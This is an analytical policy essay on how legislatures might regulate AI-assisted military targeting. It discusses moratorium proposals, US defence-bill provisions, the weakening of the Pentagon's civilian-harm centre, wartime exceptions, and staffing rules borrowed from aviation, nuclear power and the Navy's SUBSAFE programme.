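Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states can show that such systems are reliable, explainable and under meaningful human control. It argues mainly that an attacker must be able to foresee the effects of the means it uses. Simulations and trials can test machine learning only in part, and data from one war may mislead engineers about the next, so armies that field such systems early are testing them on real people.

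*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the treaty provision, also calls for a halt. It argues that imagined benefits for civilians shouldn't outweigh the harm already seen, which has come with more attacks and little human evaluation. This is a fair answer to promises about future precision, but it doesn't establish what the same armies would have done without the software. Israel didn't need software to bomb towers or loosen its limits on civilian deaths.

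The great advantage of a moratorium over a staffing rule is that it would end the multiplication of targets rather than try to manage it. Under a moratorium, Lavender would never have given Israeli officers tens of thousands of names. But its effect would depend heavily on how the word "basis" is interpreted. An army could say that AI only contributed to a list and that an officer's judgement was the basis for the attack. Banning every contribution would close this loophole, but it would also ban software that compares old and new images and finds a school. States could exempt tools that only raise doubts or remove targets.

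The countries that matter most to the moratorium are the least likely to agree to it. The Pentagon relies heavily on Maven, and a moratorium observed only by countries that don't use such systems would protect hardly anyone. Human Rights Watch's conditions for lifting the moratorium are a more practical guide than the moratorium itself. One condition is that the speed and scale of operations stay within users' "cognitive capacities", which the organisation would have to ensure.

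Technical rules also need organisations to enforce them. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that AI systems work in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### What Congress has considered

Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including some from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, but none from the Pentagon. The commission's announcement named decision-support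 systems, which most debates on autonomous weapons have not done. But the commission is a human rights forum and can't send a bill to the floor.

The bills that could become law are the House and Senate versions of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. By mid-October the House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators may drop or rewrite any of the provisions below. The table, which draws on Just Security's analysis, also includes separate Senate bills, some of which gave the committee ideas.

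| Proposal | Rules for the technology | Rules for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | Tests in realistic conditions; ways for people to intervene | Training to question and override outputs; a record of system failures |
| House defence bill | Testing and traceability | A directive that covers decision support and assigns human responsibility; reports of AI incidents |
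| Slotkin | Error rates no worse than people's, for a waiver | A ban on lethal force by autonomous weapons without human judgement |
| Schiff | Tests with civilians present | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
| Gillibrand | Testing throughout a system's life | More human review of uncertain or odd outputs |
| Kelly | Designs that help operators understand the system | Records of targeting decisions; an office for civilian harm |
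| Kelly and Cotton | None | A study of how AI affects its users' skills |

Lawmakers from both parties evidently accept that they may regulate people as well as products. In July, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported on another House bill, from two Democrats and a Republican, to keep the final decision on lethal force with humans. Their proposals mostly regulate whether a person can intervene. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the Senate text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without saying what that judgement would look like.

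The House provision on decision support is probably the most important. It would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls an earlier committee version a "big change". The provision would bring Maven's target lists under the directive for the first time. But the Pentagon would still write the details and could require very little.

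Just Security finds that none of the Senate proposals addresses the pace and scale of operations, or systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the military deploys an AI system. Most of the reporting rules concern technical failures. Records of such failures might therefore omit the Minab strike, the deadliest known targeting error of the war, after which Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

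Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners came closest to proposing a rule on tempo when they asked Congress to ensure that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". A court or an inspector could enforce this only if "enough" were defined by a number or a test result.

### The centre that Congress required

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shows how hard it can be to regulate military organisations by law. In December 2022 Congress wrote the centre into federal law as the Pentagon's focal point for preventing and responding to civilian harm. By the end of 2024, according to Just Security, the department had hired more than 160 people for the wider programme, many of whom had an established role in planning and targeting. Within a year the department had cut most of these jobs.

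Lawmakers objected at public hearings, but the hearings did not restore the staff. The Intercept (2026) reported that Hegseth repeatedly dismissed their concerns about civilian harm at a House hearing in April 2026. After the inspector general's findings in May, members told the Army's leaders that scaling back the programme was against the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

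Some officers doubt that the programme deserved saving. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that a targeting system designed for fighting insurgents is unlikely to suit a war with China, which would be faster and larger. According to the Pentagon's own plan, its measures suit both kinds of war. Deptula may be right about procedures that require hours of video before each strike, but his objection is weaker for no-strike lists, which a force can prepare in peacetime and which matter more as the number of targets grows.

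This case is weak evidence that law can't make a military care about something its leaders consider a distraction, because the law required little. The department had to operate a centre for purposes the law described, and the law also called for an annual report. It set no minimum staff, and commanders could plan a campaign without consulting the centre. The department could therefore shrink the centre to a handful of people and still argue that it complied.

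The statute did give the centre some protection. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the administration wanted to close it but needed Congress to repeal the requirement first. A small centre can train people and keep its records, and a later secretary could rebuild it more easily than start a new one.

A stronger law might set a minimum staff, guarantee access to target lists and penalise disobedience. In its defence act for 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he handed over unedited video of strikes on boats. Withholding money for new targeting software would put pressure on the programme that makes reviewers necessary. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would write another civilian-harm office into law, but without such provisions, what happened to the centre could happen to that office too.

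None of this protects a programme if Congress agrees with the secretary. Members can decline to use their powers, and a new majority can repeal the law. Legislation ought to work this way, but foreign civilians have no vote in it.

### Secrecy and the pressure of war

Staffing is a poor subject for an arms control treaty because outsiders, including rival governments, cannot count the reviewers in a classified headquarters. Secrecy is also a problem for international rules on the software, because its decision threshold is just as hidden and an officer can change it in seconds.

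Verification is a smaller problem within one country, because inspectors general and committee staff can hold clearances, read logs and interview people. The Pentagon's inspectors found how far the civilian-harm plan had lapsed, but the department refused to act on their findings, and better inspection would not have changed that.

A minimum review time set by law would be as easy to evade as one set by a commander. A legislature would do better to require evidence that a team catches planted errors when working at the speed its commander intends to use. Such a test is harder to fake, though officers could still make the errors too easy to spot.

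War creates the strongest pressure for exceptions. Israel's leaders loosened their limits on civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack, and few legislators would have voted against them that day. An absolute limit on nominations might not last a week after such an attack, and it should not apply to crews who are shooting down missiles. But if an exception is too generous, commanders will use it all the time. Slotkin's bill allows a waiver in "extraordinary circumstances", while the Senate committee's bill keeps a similar ban without that waiver.

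As a compromise, the law could let a commander exceed her review limit for seven days if she gave a written reason and her government told the legislature within 48 hours. The exception would then expire unless legislators voted to extend it, so opponents would not need to find the votes to stop it. She could still do great damage in seven days, since her forces would strike about 2,400 targets at the rate of the Iran campaign.

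### Airliners, reactors and submarines

Governments have long regulated organisations in industries where a mistake can kill many people. American regulators approve an airliner's design and separately certify the airline that flies it. They set a minimum crew, require a cabin attendant for every 50 seats and limit how long pilots may fly before they rest. A captain who has reached that limit can't fly, even if the aircraft is approved.

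Nuclear power has similar rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the number of licensed operators on each shift, generally limits their work to 72 hours in seven days, and stations its own inspectors at the plants. Many of its requirements for staff followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators who misread the situation cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The president's commission of inquiry concluded that the fundamental problems lay more with people and institutions than with equipment.

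Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but engines, radar and cockpit warnings also improved, so it is hard to say how much the crew rules contributed. The comparison still shows that a regulator can set numerical rules for staffing and fatigue without dictating how a captain lands the plane.

The Pentagon mostly supervises its own targeting, whereas airlines and power companies answer to a separate agency. A strike on the wrong house may never reach the news, while a plane crash is public within minutes. Militaries also face enemies who try to make their safety checks too slow, a pressure that airlines don't have.

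The US Navy provides a closer comparison, because it applies strict organisational rules in secret and under military pressure. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme. Its officials control the materials, workmanship and records for everything that keeps water out, and audit the shipyards involved. The Navy has lost one submarine since then, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not completed SUBSAFE certification. A separate office oversees the Navy's reactors and the training of their operators. By law its director serves for eight years, longer than almost any defence secretary, so a single administration can't easily wait for a more compliant director.

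Targeting could have an independent office of this kind, with a director who serves a long fixed term and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. But military leaders might support it less than they support SUBSAFE. Admirals back SUBSAFE partly because a bad weld can drown their own sailors, whereas a wrong label in a target database kills strangers and the headquarters that used it can carry on as before.

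A submarine's crew has a motive to be careful because their own lives are at risk. In targeting, Congress would have to supply that motive through funding and scrutiny. It could, for example, release funds for new Maven licences only after the director had reported how many reviewers each command has for every 100 target nominations, and how many planted errors they catch. Both figures would probably be classified, but committee members could still compare Central Command's with those of other commands and ask its commander to explain any difference before the next campaign.
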